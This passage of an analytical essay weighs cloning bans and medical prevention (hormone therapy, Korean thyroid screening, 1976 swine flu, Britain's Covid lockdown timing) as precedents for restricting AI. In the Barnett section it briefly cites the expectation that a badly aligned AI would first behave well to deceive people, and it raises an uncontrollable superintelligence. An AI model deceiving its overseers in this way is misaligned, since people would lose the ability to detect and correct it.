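Karpf thinks ordinary research rules mattered more. A university team that secretly cloned a child would have to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reports. Every member would risk dismissal, and the junior ones would never find another job. The team would also need a lot of money for uncertain basic research, which private investors seldom fund. This explanation fits what scientists with the relevant skills did. Mitalipov's group, the first to make cloned human embryos that yielded stem cells, did not try to start a pregnancy. In Live Science's *Monkeys Have Been Cloned, Paving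 the Way for Human Cloning*, Poo said he expected neither the public nor the government to allow anyone to extend his methods to people.

Many of these obstacles would have existed without a ban. Ethics boards would have refused to approve a procedure with such a poor record in animals, and Karpf's argument about funding applies to any expensive science with no obvious product. The bans probably did little to prevent cloning before 2013 and have helped somewhat since, mainly by making it certain that a cloner would lose a respectable career. That may be enough to justify them, since a ban on implanting cloned embryos has few downsides.

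### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 it became public that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had used CRISPR to edit human embryos and that two babies had been born from them. A third edited baby was born some months later. Scientists had widely regarded heritable editing as off limits, much like cloning, but He Jiankui broke that norm about six years after researchers first described CRISPR as an editing tool. At the end of 2019 China sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

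The main practical difference is that editing was much easier than cloning. An edited embryo goes through ordinary IVF, while a cloner would need many surrogates and have to hide a long series of miscarriages. He Jiankui's case suggests that disapproval alone will not stop every ambitious scientist once the procedure is easy, and that the difficulty of cloning prevented much of what people credit the bans with preventing. But the comparison rests on one man, and editing also offered parents and scientists more than cloning did.

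Greely thinks the prison sentence may have deterred others, or at least made them more careful about where they work. It could not help the three children, who will live with any effects of the editing.

### What the bans cost stem cell research

The dispute about cloning babies also affected research cloning, which scientists hoped would supply patients with matching tissue. Research cloning faced state bans and a lack of federal money. Experts told Medical Xpress (2016) that moral opposition to cloning babies had also clouded opinion of the technique's medical uses. One of them, Rosario Isasi, insisted that research would not lead to reproductive cloning if ethical safeguards were in place.

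It is hard to say how much these restrictions delayed the research. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 11 cell lines made from 185 eggs in 2005, but by the end of that year investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent. Mitalipov's group obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007. It did the same with human embryos in 2013, partly by adding caffeine to the liquid in which they grew, and by 2014 researchers had repeated the human result with adult cells.

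The biology was probably a larger obstacle to research cloning than American restrictions were. If the restrictions had been the main obstacle, scientists in countries that allowed research cloning should have succeeded first. Britain had permitted it under licence since 2001, but no British laboratory succeeded before the one in Oregon. The restrictions could still have delayed the work, because federal funding could have paid for many more laboratories to look for the missing steps.

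By 2013 cloning human embryos for stem cells had also lost much of its value. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave like embryonic stem cells by adding a few genes, and a year later he and James Thomson separately did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells carry the patient's own DNA, as cells from a cloned embryo would, but making them requires no eggs or embryos. Greely said in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* that "we can effectively do the same thing with skin cells". Patients waiting for matched tissue therefore lost much less from the restrictions than they would have if cloning had remained the only way to make it.

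Kass's forecast that adult stem cells would make research cloning unnecessary proved roughly right, but in 2001 nobody had yet made the cells that replaced cloning, so legislators who relied on him were lucky. They were also lucky to have left animal cloning legal, because Yamanaka has said that Dolly, the cloned sheep, motivated him to start making stem cells from adult cells. A ban that covered animal cloning might have delayed his discovery, which is why the narrower bans did so little harm to research.

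### Cloning as a precedent for AI

Supporters of limits on AI often cite cloning as evidence that people can choose not to develop a technology. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes capping the computation used to train and run AI systems, so that nobody builds one better than the best human experts at nearly everything. He answers those who think such systems are inevitable by arguing that humanity has already chosen not to develop, or to stop advancing, human cloning, human germ-line engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons.

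The list needs two qualifications. He Jiankui carried out human germ-line engineering five years before Aguirre wrote. And people refrained from cloning humans only partly by choice, since for many years nobody could have done it. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre makes the more careful point that militaries chose not to raise armies of cloned soldiers, and that others have had much less success when they tried to stop a major power from developing something it strongly wanted. On that reading, the precedent applies only if the leading AI powers themselves come to want a limit.

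Karpf makes a more modest use of the case, to dispute the claim that a technology is inevitable. Seed said in 1998 that if he did not clone a human, someone else would, and Karpf says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the same argument about AI that matches human abilities. Cloning shows that people who confidently argue this can be wrong. But Karpf thinks human cloning stalled largely because public funders would not pay for it and private investors avoid uncertain research. That explanation does not carry over to AI, because private companies pay for most of the work on advanced AI.

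### Barnett's objections

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a taboo on advanced AI was less likely to last than the one on cloning. He thought a taboo lasting decades was possible but improbable.

His first reason was that several well-funded companies were trying to build human-level AI, and he doubted that this had ever been true of human cloning. The contrast is even stronger in 2026. Clonaid and the few fertility doctors who pursued human cloning had nothing like the money or political influence of the largest technology companies. One reply is that eugenics also had powerful and respectable supporters until the Nazis discredited it. But it took an atrocity to discredit eugenics, and people who want a preventive ban want to act before one happens.

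Barnett also argued that AI pays more than cloning, and sooner. He was right, and the size of the reward is much easier to see now than it was in 2023. Aguirre accepts that a limit would have a "real cost" in slower medical progress, but he argues that weaker and more specialised systems could provide nearly all the benefits people want, and that people could build stronger ones later if they were shown to be safe. If he is right, the comparison with cloning should count only the extra profit from the last and most dangerous step. That may be far smaller than the profit from AI as a whole, but no company has yet shown that it would be content to forgo it.

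The third objection was that software can be copied. Barnett guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, and that the next clone would require repeating the whole procedure. He expected that training a human-level AI would eventually cost only about $1 million, and that anyone with the file could then run it. Copying is as easy as he said, but training a frontier model has not become that cheap and still takes enormous clusters of specialised chips. Aguirre wants to regulate those clusters, because one company makes the machines that etch the chips and another manufactures most of the chips. He concedes that as hardware and algorithms improved, the rule would cover ever smaller clusters and become more intrusive.

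Easy copying makes a ban harder to maintain, but it also makes late action less useful. When He Jiankui broke the rule on editing embryos, the damage was confined to three children and the authorities could imprison him. If a single developer built an uncontrollable superintelligence, or if someone leaked the model file, there might be no way to undo it. A ban on superintelligence might therefore have to prevent every violation, whereas the norm against cloning could have survived an occasional one. This is a reason to start early, but also to doubt that a taboo like the one on cloning would be enough.

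Barnett also observed that cloning disgusts people, while few felt anything similar about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Supporters of a pause replied that people might feel it once robots could do their jobs, perhaps within a year or two. Instead, more than a billion people now use AI. But a ban may not require disgust. Aguirre refers to polls in which a strong majority opposed building machines smarter than people, and someone can hold that view while using a chatbot every day. A ban based on that view would have to rest on an argument about future systems, which is less reliable than disgust at the technology itself.

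He also expected that the world would never fully agree about the danger, partly because a badly aligned AI would at first appear to behave well to deceive people. There is still no full agreement, but his prediction about how such an AI would behave looks weaker in 2026, since models far from superintelligent already misbehave in ways their developers and outside testers can see.

His point about shared hardware is only partly right. The same kinds of chips run video games, so he thought a taboo would have to cover many things people consider harmless. Supporters of a pause answer that a law could restrict only very large concentrations of chips and leave consumers alone. That works as long as dangerous training requires such concentrations.

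### Useful technologies that nobody built

Barnett has since taken a stronger position. In an essay quoted by the Cosmos Institute, he and two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue that AI agents able to replace human workers "will inevitably be created" because they will be very useful. The cloning ban cannot refute this claim, because cloning was never very useful. A better test is whether people have given up technologies that promised a large advantage.

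Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects cases in which governments gave up weapons or never built them. Governments considered or started some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

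Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because weapons that were never built get little attention. People also tend to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked, and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced ahead. His survey corrects for this, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds because it leaves out failed attempts to stop a technology. He also acknowledges that motives are hard to establish. Some governments stopped because of risk, treaties or public pressure, and others because of cost, infighting or a belief that the technology would not work.

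Maas found that restraint had been more likely when a technology took many steps to build and brought in no money along the way, when a single institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it. Human cloning largely met the first condition and fully met the last. In 2022 he judged all three weak or absent in AI, and he did not conclude that restraining it would be easy or even desirable. Since then, AI companies have sold a series of intermediate products, and developers in several countries now compete. A government that wanted to stop the next step would therefore have to oppose an industry that already profits from the earlier ones.

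## Prevention in healthy people and the harm it can do

Medicine is a good place to test the saying that prevention is better than cure, because doctors can give a preventive treatment to thousands of people, withhold it from thousands of others and compare the results. Some of these treatments have saved millions of lives, but others have injured people who would have been better off without them.

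Doctors distinguish three levels of prevention:

- Primary prevention stops a disease from starting, as a vaccine does.
- Secondary prevention finds a disease before it causes symptoms, usually through screening, so that doctors can treat it early.
- Tertiary prevention limits the damage from an illness the patient already has, as rehabilitation does after a stroke.

Heart specialists also use "secondary prevention" to mean preventing another heart attack in someone with known heart disease. Banning a technology before anyone has built it resembles primary prevention, while watching a new technology for signs of danger resembles screening.

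### Smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its vaccination campaign, smallpox was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

The vaccine killed roughly one in every million people who received it for the first time. That risk was tiny compared with the danger of smallpox wherever the disease was common. But the United States had its last outbreak in 1949, and by the 1960s the vaccine was killing several Americans a year while smallpox was killing none. American health officials stopped recommending it for all children in the early 1970s, before the disease had disappeared elsewhere. The vaccine still worked as well as before, but smallpox was now much less of a threat to American children.

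### How the benefit shrinks as the risk falls

The same thing happens with drugs. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and causes serious bleeding in 4 of every 1,000 people who take it for ten years. The number needed to treat is how many people have to take the drug for one of them to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the absolute reduction in risk, so if the drug lowers a patient's risk from 20% to 15%, the number is 1/0.05, or 20.

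| Risk of a heart attack in ten years | Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 treated | Number needed to treat | Serious bleeds per 1,000 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 20 | 4 |
| 4% | 10 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.8% | 2 | 500 | 4 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 25% reduction in heart attacks to all three groups. But if a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the drug harms the third group more than it helps them. The break-even point is a heart attack risk of 1.6%, the rate of bleeding (0.4%) divided by the share of heart attacks prevented (25%).

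Doctors could respond by treating only people at high risk, but they would miss most of the disease. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, illustrated this with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so many babies that they accounted for half the cases. Mothers of 40 and over accounted for 13%. To prevent most cases of such a condition, a health service has to reach many people who would have been fine anyway. A measure can therefore do a population a lot of good while offering each person in it very little, which Rose called the prevention paradox.

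When each person gains so little, a small side effect can cancel the gain. Rose cited a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seemed to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. He warned that risks of this size may be impossible to detect. He was willing to presume that removing an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke or polluted air, was safe. But he thought doctors who wanted to add something new, such as a drug, should have to produce evidence that it was safe.

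### Hormones for healthy women

In the 1990s more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone, progestin, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). They took it to treat the symptoms of menopause, and also on the assumption that it would prevent heart disease and dementia. That assumption was reasonable, because hormones improved women's cholesterol, experiments on monkeys were encouraging, and many observational studies had found 40 to 50% less heart disease among women who took them.

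The women in those studies, however, had chosen whether to take hormones. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* describes the "healthy user" bias that results. Women on hormones tended to be richer and healthier, to exercise and to see doctors, so they would probably have had fewer heart attacks than other women even without the pills.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, removed this bias by assigning the treatment at random. Between 1993 and 1998 it recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, few of whom had ever had heart trouble. It gave 8,506 of them a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and the other 8,102 a placebo. The trial was meant to last 8.5 years, but in May 2002 an independent safety board advised the investigators to stop after an average of 5.2. They published the results in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal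 Women* (2002):

| Cases per 10,000 women per year | Hormones | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 |

Over the whole trial, about one woman in a hundred suffered a serious event because of the hormones, after allowing for the cancers and fractures they prevented. Death rates were almost the same in both groups. Breast cancer, not heart disease, crossed the board's limit for stopping the trial. The heart result was less certain. After the investigators corrected for checking the data repeatedly, it was compatible with anything from a 15% reduction in risk to a 97% increase. Even a 15% reduction would be far smaller than the 40 to 50% doctors had been counting on.

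The women were 63 on average, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause, and critics asked whether younger women would have done better. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Rossouw et al., 2007) combined the data with those from a parallel trial of oestrogen alone. Hormones were associated with 6 fewer cases of heart disease per 10,000 women per year among women less than ten years past menopause, and 17 more among those 20 or more years past it. The trend did not meet the study's own standard for statistical significance. The risk of stroke rose regardless of age, by about 9 cases per 10,000 women per year according to NEJM Clinician. On these estimates, the extra strokes outnumbered the cases of heart disease prevented even among women less than ten years past menopause.

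A later analysis of women with hot flushes, *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms* (2025), found that hormone therapy had no clear effect on cardiovascular disease at ages 50 to 59 but was linked to a large increase at 70 and over. That supports giving hormones to younger women to treat their symptoms, but not to prevent heart disease.

The reaction to the trial did harm too. OPB reports that prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, including younger women with symptoms. The FDA put its most serious warning on every oestrogen product, although the trial had tested only pills. In November 2025 the agency began removing most of these warnings, and the US health department announced that women who start within ten years of menopause may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as half. The investigators replied in the Women's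 Health Initiative's *News from the WHI Study* (2025) that no new trial of similar size had changed the balance of risks, and that nobody should take oral hormones to prevent chronic disease.

Rossouw added that it is not feasible to run a trial of whether starting hormones early protects women into old age. Most of the new evidence is therefore the kind that misled doctors before 2002. In September 2026, for example, researchers reported a 22% lower risk of heart disease among women who took hormones, but they warned against using the finding to justify prescribing hormones for prevention, according to HealthDay's *Hormone therapy for menopause might have heart health benefits*.

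### Thyroid screening in South Korea

Screening can harm healthy people even when the test is safe. South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but clinics had ultrasound machines and offered thyroid scans as an extra for $30 to $50. Many people have small thyroid cancers that will never harm them, and the scans found these in huge numbers. Gilbert Welch, an American doctor who studied the episode, explained in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* that the rate of diagnosis rose 15-fold within two decades while the death rate stayed flat.

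Doctors call this overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have made the patient ill. Unlike in a false alarm, the cancer is real, but neither doctor nor patient can tell that it would have stayed harmless. Nearly all the Korean patients had treatment. About two thirds had radical surgery and need replacement hormones for life. Of 15,000 who had operations, 11% were left with underactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium in the blood, and 2% with paralysed vocal cords.

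After a public debate about overdiagnosis, the number of new cases fell by more than 40% in three years. Jung, Park and Kang (2025), in *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies*, give the figures from the national cancer registry:

| Year | New cases | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12,833 | 330 | 1.28 |
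| 2012 | 44,798 | 376 | 1.06 |
| 2015 | 25,576 | 341 | 0.85 |
| 2018 | 29,070 | 372 | 0.80 |

The age-adjusted death rate fell slowly while diagnoses rose sharply, and it kept falling after diagnoses dropped. Screening may have prevented a few deaths that don't show in these totals, since its effects would take years to appear. But *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a July 2026 review, reports that no randomised trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works.

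In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that the death rate among patients had more than tripled, from 0.76 per 1,000 a year for those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. They worried that cutting back had led doctors to overlook dangerous cancers. Jung and colleagues replied that the death rate among patients rose because fewer harmless tumours were being counted, so dangerous ones made up a larger share. This is the better explanation, because the death rate in the whole population fell.

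The same illusion makes expanded screening look good. The Canadian epidemiologist David Sackett (1987) warned that early detection always appears to improve survival, even if the treatment is worthless. A man who will die of cancer at 70 survives for three years if doctors find it when he is 67, and for ten if they find it when he is 60. A regulator could make a similar mistake if it flagged hundreds of harmless products and then took the low number of injuries as a sign of success.

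### Sackett's standard of evidence

In 2002, soon after the hormone trial stopped, Sackett argued that prevention needs stronger evidence than treatment. When a sick patient asks for help, the doctor promises only to try, and if the illness is advancing quickly, the doctor may have to rely on experience and basic physiology. Those who practise preventive medicine seek out people who feel well and tell them what to do, sometimes with the law behind them. Sackett thought that this implies a promise that those people will, on average, be better off, and that only randomised trials can justify making it. He listed earlier disasters caused by relying on weaker evidence, such as giving extra oxygen to healthy premature babies, which damaged their eyes, and putting babies to sleep face down, which contributed to cot deaths.

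One critic objected that doctors were right to treat high blood pressure, diabetes and HIV in people without symptoms. But Sackett did not oppose all prevention, and trials had shown that drugs for high blood pressure work. The smallpox vaccine is a harder case for him, because it spread around the world long before modern randomised trials, and its effect was large enough to see without them. Trials matter most when the benefit is so small that the better health of people who choose the treatment could explain it.

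Sackett's standard would rule out almost every early restriction on technology. A legislature imposes such a ban on people who have not yet been harmed, and it can rarely test the ban in a controlled trial. But a company that releases a dangerous technology also intervenes in the lives of healthy people who never asked for it. Under Sackett's argument, the burden of proof therefore depends on whether the ban or the release counts as the treatment.

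Rose's distinction helps a little here. If a ban only keeps a new exposure out of people's lives, it is more like clean air than like a drug, and Rose would presume it safe. The comparison fits the ban on cloning babies fairly well. It is less convincing for a technology that might cure diseases, because people who are already ill would suffer from the delay.

### When nobody can run a trial

Some technologies cannot be tested in a trial. The hormone trial worked because it compared thousands of separate women and the board could stop it when the harm appeared. Most of the women were no worse off, and doctors could change what they prescribed. If a single failure could kill everyone or release something nobody could recall, there would be no control group, and people might not survive to use the result.

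To be 95% confident that a procedure fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, someone has to carry it out about 3,000 times without a failure. That is practical for a pill. But when a single failure is irreversible, testing the technology creates the danger that people wanted to avoid, so it makes no sense to demand trial results before restricting it.

This reply is sound, but it removes only the demand for a trial. Those who want a restriction still need evidence that an irreversible failure is a realistic possibility, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe. That evidence will have to come from partial tests, known mechanisms and comparisons with similar cases, all of which can mislead badly, as they did with hormones. Compared with placebo, the tablets in the hormone trial lowered women's "bad" cholesterol by about 13%, as doctors had hoped, but the women taking them had more heart attacks.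 Developers who rely on partial tests to argue that a technology is safe face the same problem.

A restriction is often easier to test than the technology, provided that regulators can adjust it as they learn, as Parson recommends. South Korean doctors cut back on thyroid screening within a few years once they saw its effects, though they could not reverse the thyroid removals already done.

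## Swine flu in 1976 and Covid-19 in 2020

Health officials who face a new virus may have only weeks to decide what to do, whereas South Korean doctors had years to notice that they were overtreating thyroid cancer. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came. In 2020 the British government made the opposite mistake and waited while Covid-19 spread.

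### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, came down with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency for infectious diseases, identified the virus in him and three others as swine flu.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study requested by the US health secretary, explains why this worried the agency. The recruits seemed to have caught the virus from each other, not from pigs. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed a change this large in the virus's surface proteins, and they expected one by about 1979. A virus of the same type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

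By early March doctors had found 13 cases of illness at the base, one of them fatal. Blood tests suggested that many more recruits had caught the virus without falling seriously ill. Neustadt and Fineberg put the number at up to 500, but *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, written by the man who then directed the federal institute for infectious disease research, recalls about 200. Nobody could find the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

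In earlier pandemics, manufacturers had not had time to make much vaccine before the disease arrived. This time they had about six months.

### From private odds to a public promise

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected flu researchers, thought a pandemic very likely but expected it to be fairly mild. Few expected anything like 1918, because doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu. None offered a number at the meeting, because they regarded their estimates as personal judgment and not science.

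Over the next two weeks, officials described the danger in stronger and stronger terms:

- On 13 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". He mentioned the link to 1918 but did not estimate how severe the disease would be.
- On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that according to projections the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".
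- On 24 March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be. If it had a 2% chance of spreading widely and a 2% chance of being very deadly, the chance of another 1918 pandemic was one in 2,500. Even if both chances were 20%, it was only 4%.

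When Mathews asked for the probability of a pandemic, an aide told him it was unknown. He took this to mean it was more than zero, and he thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to act on. Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected, and nobody did. One of them later regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was real.

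Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the programme thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They wrote that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff had raised it with the White House. But the second fact listed in Sencer's own memo was that the new virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the memo then gave the death toll.

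### Guillain-Barré syndrome and the halt

Vaccination began late, on 1 October, partly because manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. Ten days later three elderly people died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. The deaths were almost certainly a coincidence. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. It might have been better to explain this before the programme started.

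A more serious alarm came in late November, when a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually spreads upwards through the body and is occasionally fatal. About 5,000 Americans a year got the syndrome even without the vaccine, so the CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The early results suggested a higher risk among the vaccinated, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme.

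In January 1977 the CDC's advisers reviewed fuller data. The risk of Guillain-Barré was about 1 in 105,000 for a vaccinated person, eleven times the risk for an unvaccinated one, and the risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths. In 2006 Sencer and Millar accepted that there seemed to be more cases than expected, but still considered it unclear whether the vaccine had caused them.

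These risks were low enough that mass vaccination could have been a reasonable bet in March. If all 213 million Americans had been vaccinated, about 107 would have died of Guillain-Barré. The pandemic of 1957 killed more than 60,000 Americans, and experts thought flu vaccines prevented 60 to 80% of cases. If vaccination prevented 70% of the deaths in a pandemic of that size, it would save 42,000 lives. The programme would therefore save more lives than it took, on average, if the chance of such a pandemic was above about one in 400. Even the sceptical advisers had put the chance of a pandemic at eight times that.

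The calculation makes the programme look better than it was, because nobody had measured how well flu vaccines prevented deaths, and it leaves out the 2,000 or so people who would have suffered paralysis. It also uses the odds of a pandemic from March. By October the virus had gone eight months without starting another outbreak, so a pandemic was much less likely than in the spring, but the government vaccinated people as if the odds had not changed.

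### One decision that should have been two

Neustadt and Fineberg blame this largely on the way Sencer framed the choice. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for months. The decision to make the vaccine was therefore urgent, but the decision to inject it could wait until the vaccine existed. Sencer combined the two into a single "go or no go" with a deadline two weeks away.

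At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington had asked the others at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should always have to answer a broader question: what evidence would make them change course, and what would they do instead? Ford had announced the programme without any such conditions, so he had no basis for reconsidering it when the summer passed without swine flu. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they suggest that Sencer could have tied the start of vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

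Sencer's staff rejected stockpiling because people need about two weeks after a flu shot to become immune but can fall ill within days of infection. Air travellers could also carry the virus across the country before clinics opened. Sceptical state officials replied that they could have vaccinated everyone within two months of a new outbreak. That seems optimistic. The programme vaccinated 6.4 million people in its best week, a rate that would have covered about a quarter of the population in two months. A visible epidemic would probably have sped up vaccination. Vice President Rockefeller suggested asking the military how to do the job in two to four weeks, but nobody followed up.

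So stockpiling would have protected Americans less if the pandemic had come, but it would have spared them almost all the harm in the much more likely case that it did not. The government was right to make the vaccine, but it is hard to defend giving it to 40 million people when there had been no second outbreak. Even Sencer and Millar call the decision to begin vaccination "worthy of serious question and debate", though they maintain that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They add that the programme's direct cost, $137 million, was tiny compared with that of a pandemic.

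That figure leaves out the effect of a false alarm on the next warning. Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026) gives an example from the 2009 swine flu. World Health Organization officials calculated that it could kill between two and seven million people. The official count reached only 18,000, although later estimates were in the hundreds of thousands. A Canadian doctor called the agency the "World Hysteria Organization", and on 3 March 2020 the American radio host Dennis Prager used the same phrase to dismiss its warnings about Covid-19. His remark shows that people remember false alarms for a long time, though not that governments delayed for this reason.

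### What a week of waiting costs

While an epidemic grows unchecked, the number of infected people doubles at a roughly constant interval. If the number doubles every d days, waiting t days to act multiplies it by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of three days, waiting a week multiplies the number by 2^(7/3), or about five.

| Infections double every | Increase after one week | Increase after two weeks |
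|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 7 times | 49 times |
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 10 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

Covid-19 seems to have been near the top of this table in early 2020. Dehning and colleagues modelled the German epidemic in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* and estimated that infections at first grew by about 29% a day, doubling roughly every two and a half days. A model of China by Yang and colleagues, summarised in *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, put the total by the end of April at 40,991 cases if the government had acted five days earlier than it did, and at 351,874 if it had acted five days later. In that model, a ten-day delay led to almost nine times as many cases.

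Deaths are a late sign of how far a virus has spread. Covid-19 deaths came about three weeks after infection on average, enough time for infections to double seven times if they doubled every three days. If one infection in a hundred is fatal, the first death suggests that about 100 people were infected three weeks earlier, and that about 13,000 have been infected by the time of the death. A government that waits for a convincing number of deaths before acting therefore faces a much larger epidemic than those deaths indicate.

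This changes the value of waiting to learn more, the option value that Fisher described. In the summer of 1976 waiting did little harm, because the virus was not spreading and each month without spread was evidence that it never would. In March 2020 officials could also learn a lot in a week, but infections might grow fivefold in that time. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* makes the same point about the start of the pandemic, when there was "effectively no time to learn about the disease" before governments had to choose. Governments could hold measures in reserve only after strong restrictions had brought the virus under control.

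### Britain's lost week

The British government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, the order should have come a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The inquiry also concluded that if the government had introduced the milder measures sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

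The 48% reduction in deaths is smaller than the doubling arithmetic predicts. If deaths grow in proportion to infections, a fivefold difference in infections should mean 80% fewer deaths. A 48% reduction implies that infections were doubling only about once a week. One likely reason is that people had already begun keeping their distance after 16 March, so an earlier lockdown would have replaced a week of partial restraint.

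The model's treatment of that week was disputed. The figure came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Ed Humpherson, who heads the regulator of official statistics, questioned how the inquiry had presented it. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the team's paper had not made clear whether it allowed for the voluntary measures. He accepted that the inquiry had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty, but stood by its finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

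The inquiry's wording had varied. Baroness Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that "the evidence suggests" the lower death toll. The report stated that an earlier lockdown "would have resulted in" it, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, critics of lockdowns, complained that this turned speculative modelling into historical fact. They had already argued in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2025) that the inquiry drew conclusions without properly considering other explanations.

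They are right about the wording, but models of this kind have other weaknesses too. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* modelled what would have happened if the United States and Britain had acted five days sooner. It moved the decline in transmission earlier without changing its speed, which assumes that people would have responded just as strongly when the danger was less visible. That may be too optimistic, since fear of the virus probably made people comply.

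The inquiry also counted deaths only up to 1 July, so its total of 23,000 does not show how many would have been avoided for good. Some might only have been postponed, because people who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the autumn. Others would have been avoided altogether, because doctors were getting better at treating the disease and Britain began vaccinating in December.

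Comparisons between places give less clear results than the models do. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order had only a modest effect overall on how long cases and deaths took to peak, although the effect was strong in regions that acted late. The researchers suggested that there may be a date after which an order achieves much less. They measured the time to the peak, not the number of deaths, so their result does not contradict the inquiry's estimate.

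Heneghan objects more fundamentally that lockdown may not have worked at all. He points out that Sweden did not lock down. He also argues that if the order had reversed the epidemic, deaths should have started to fall about four weeks later, allowing 21 days from infection to death and another week for infections within households. If they fell sooner, infections must have been declining before 23 March. That would be a good reason not to give the legal order all the credit, but a weak reason to wait. Something else must then have slowed the virus, most likely the changes people made after 16 March, and they could have made those changes earlier.

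### The price of the lockdown

Lockdowns closed schools and businesses and kept people away from their families. The inquiry found that the simple message to stay at home discouraged some people from seeking medical help, and that governments gave too little thought to the foreseeable harm to vulnerable people. An estimate of deaths avoided is not enough to judge whether a lockdown was worth these harms.

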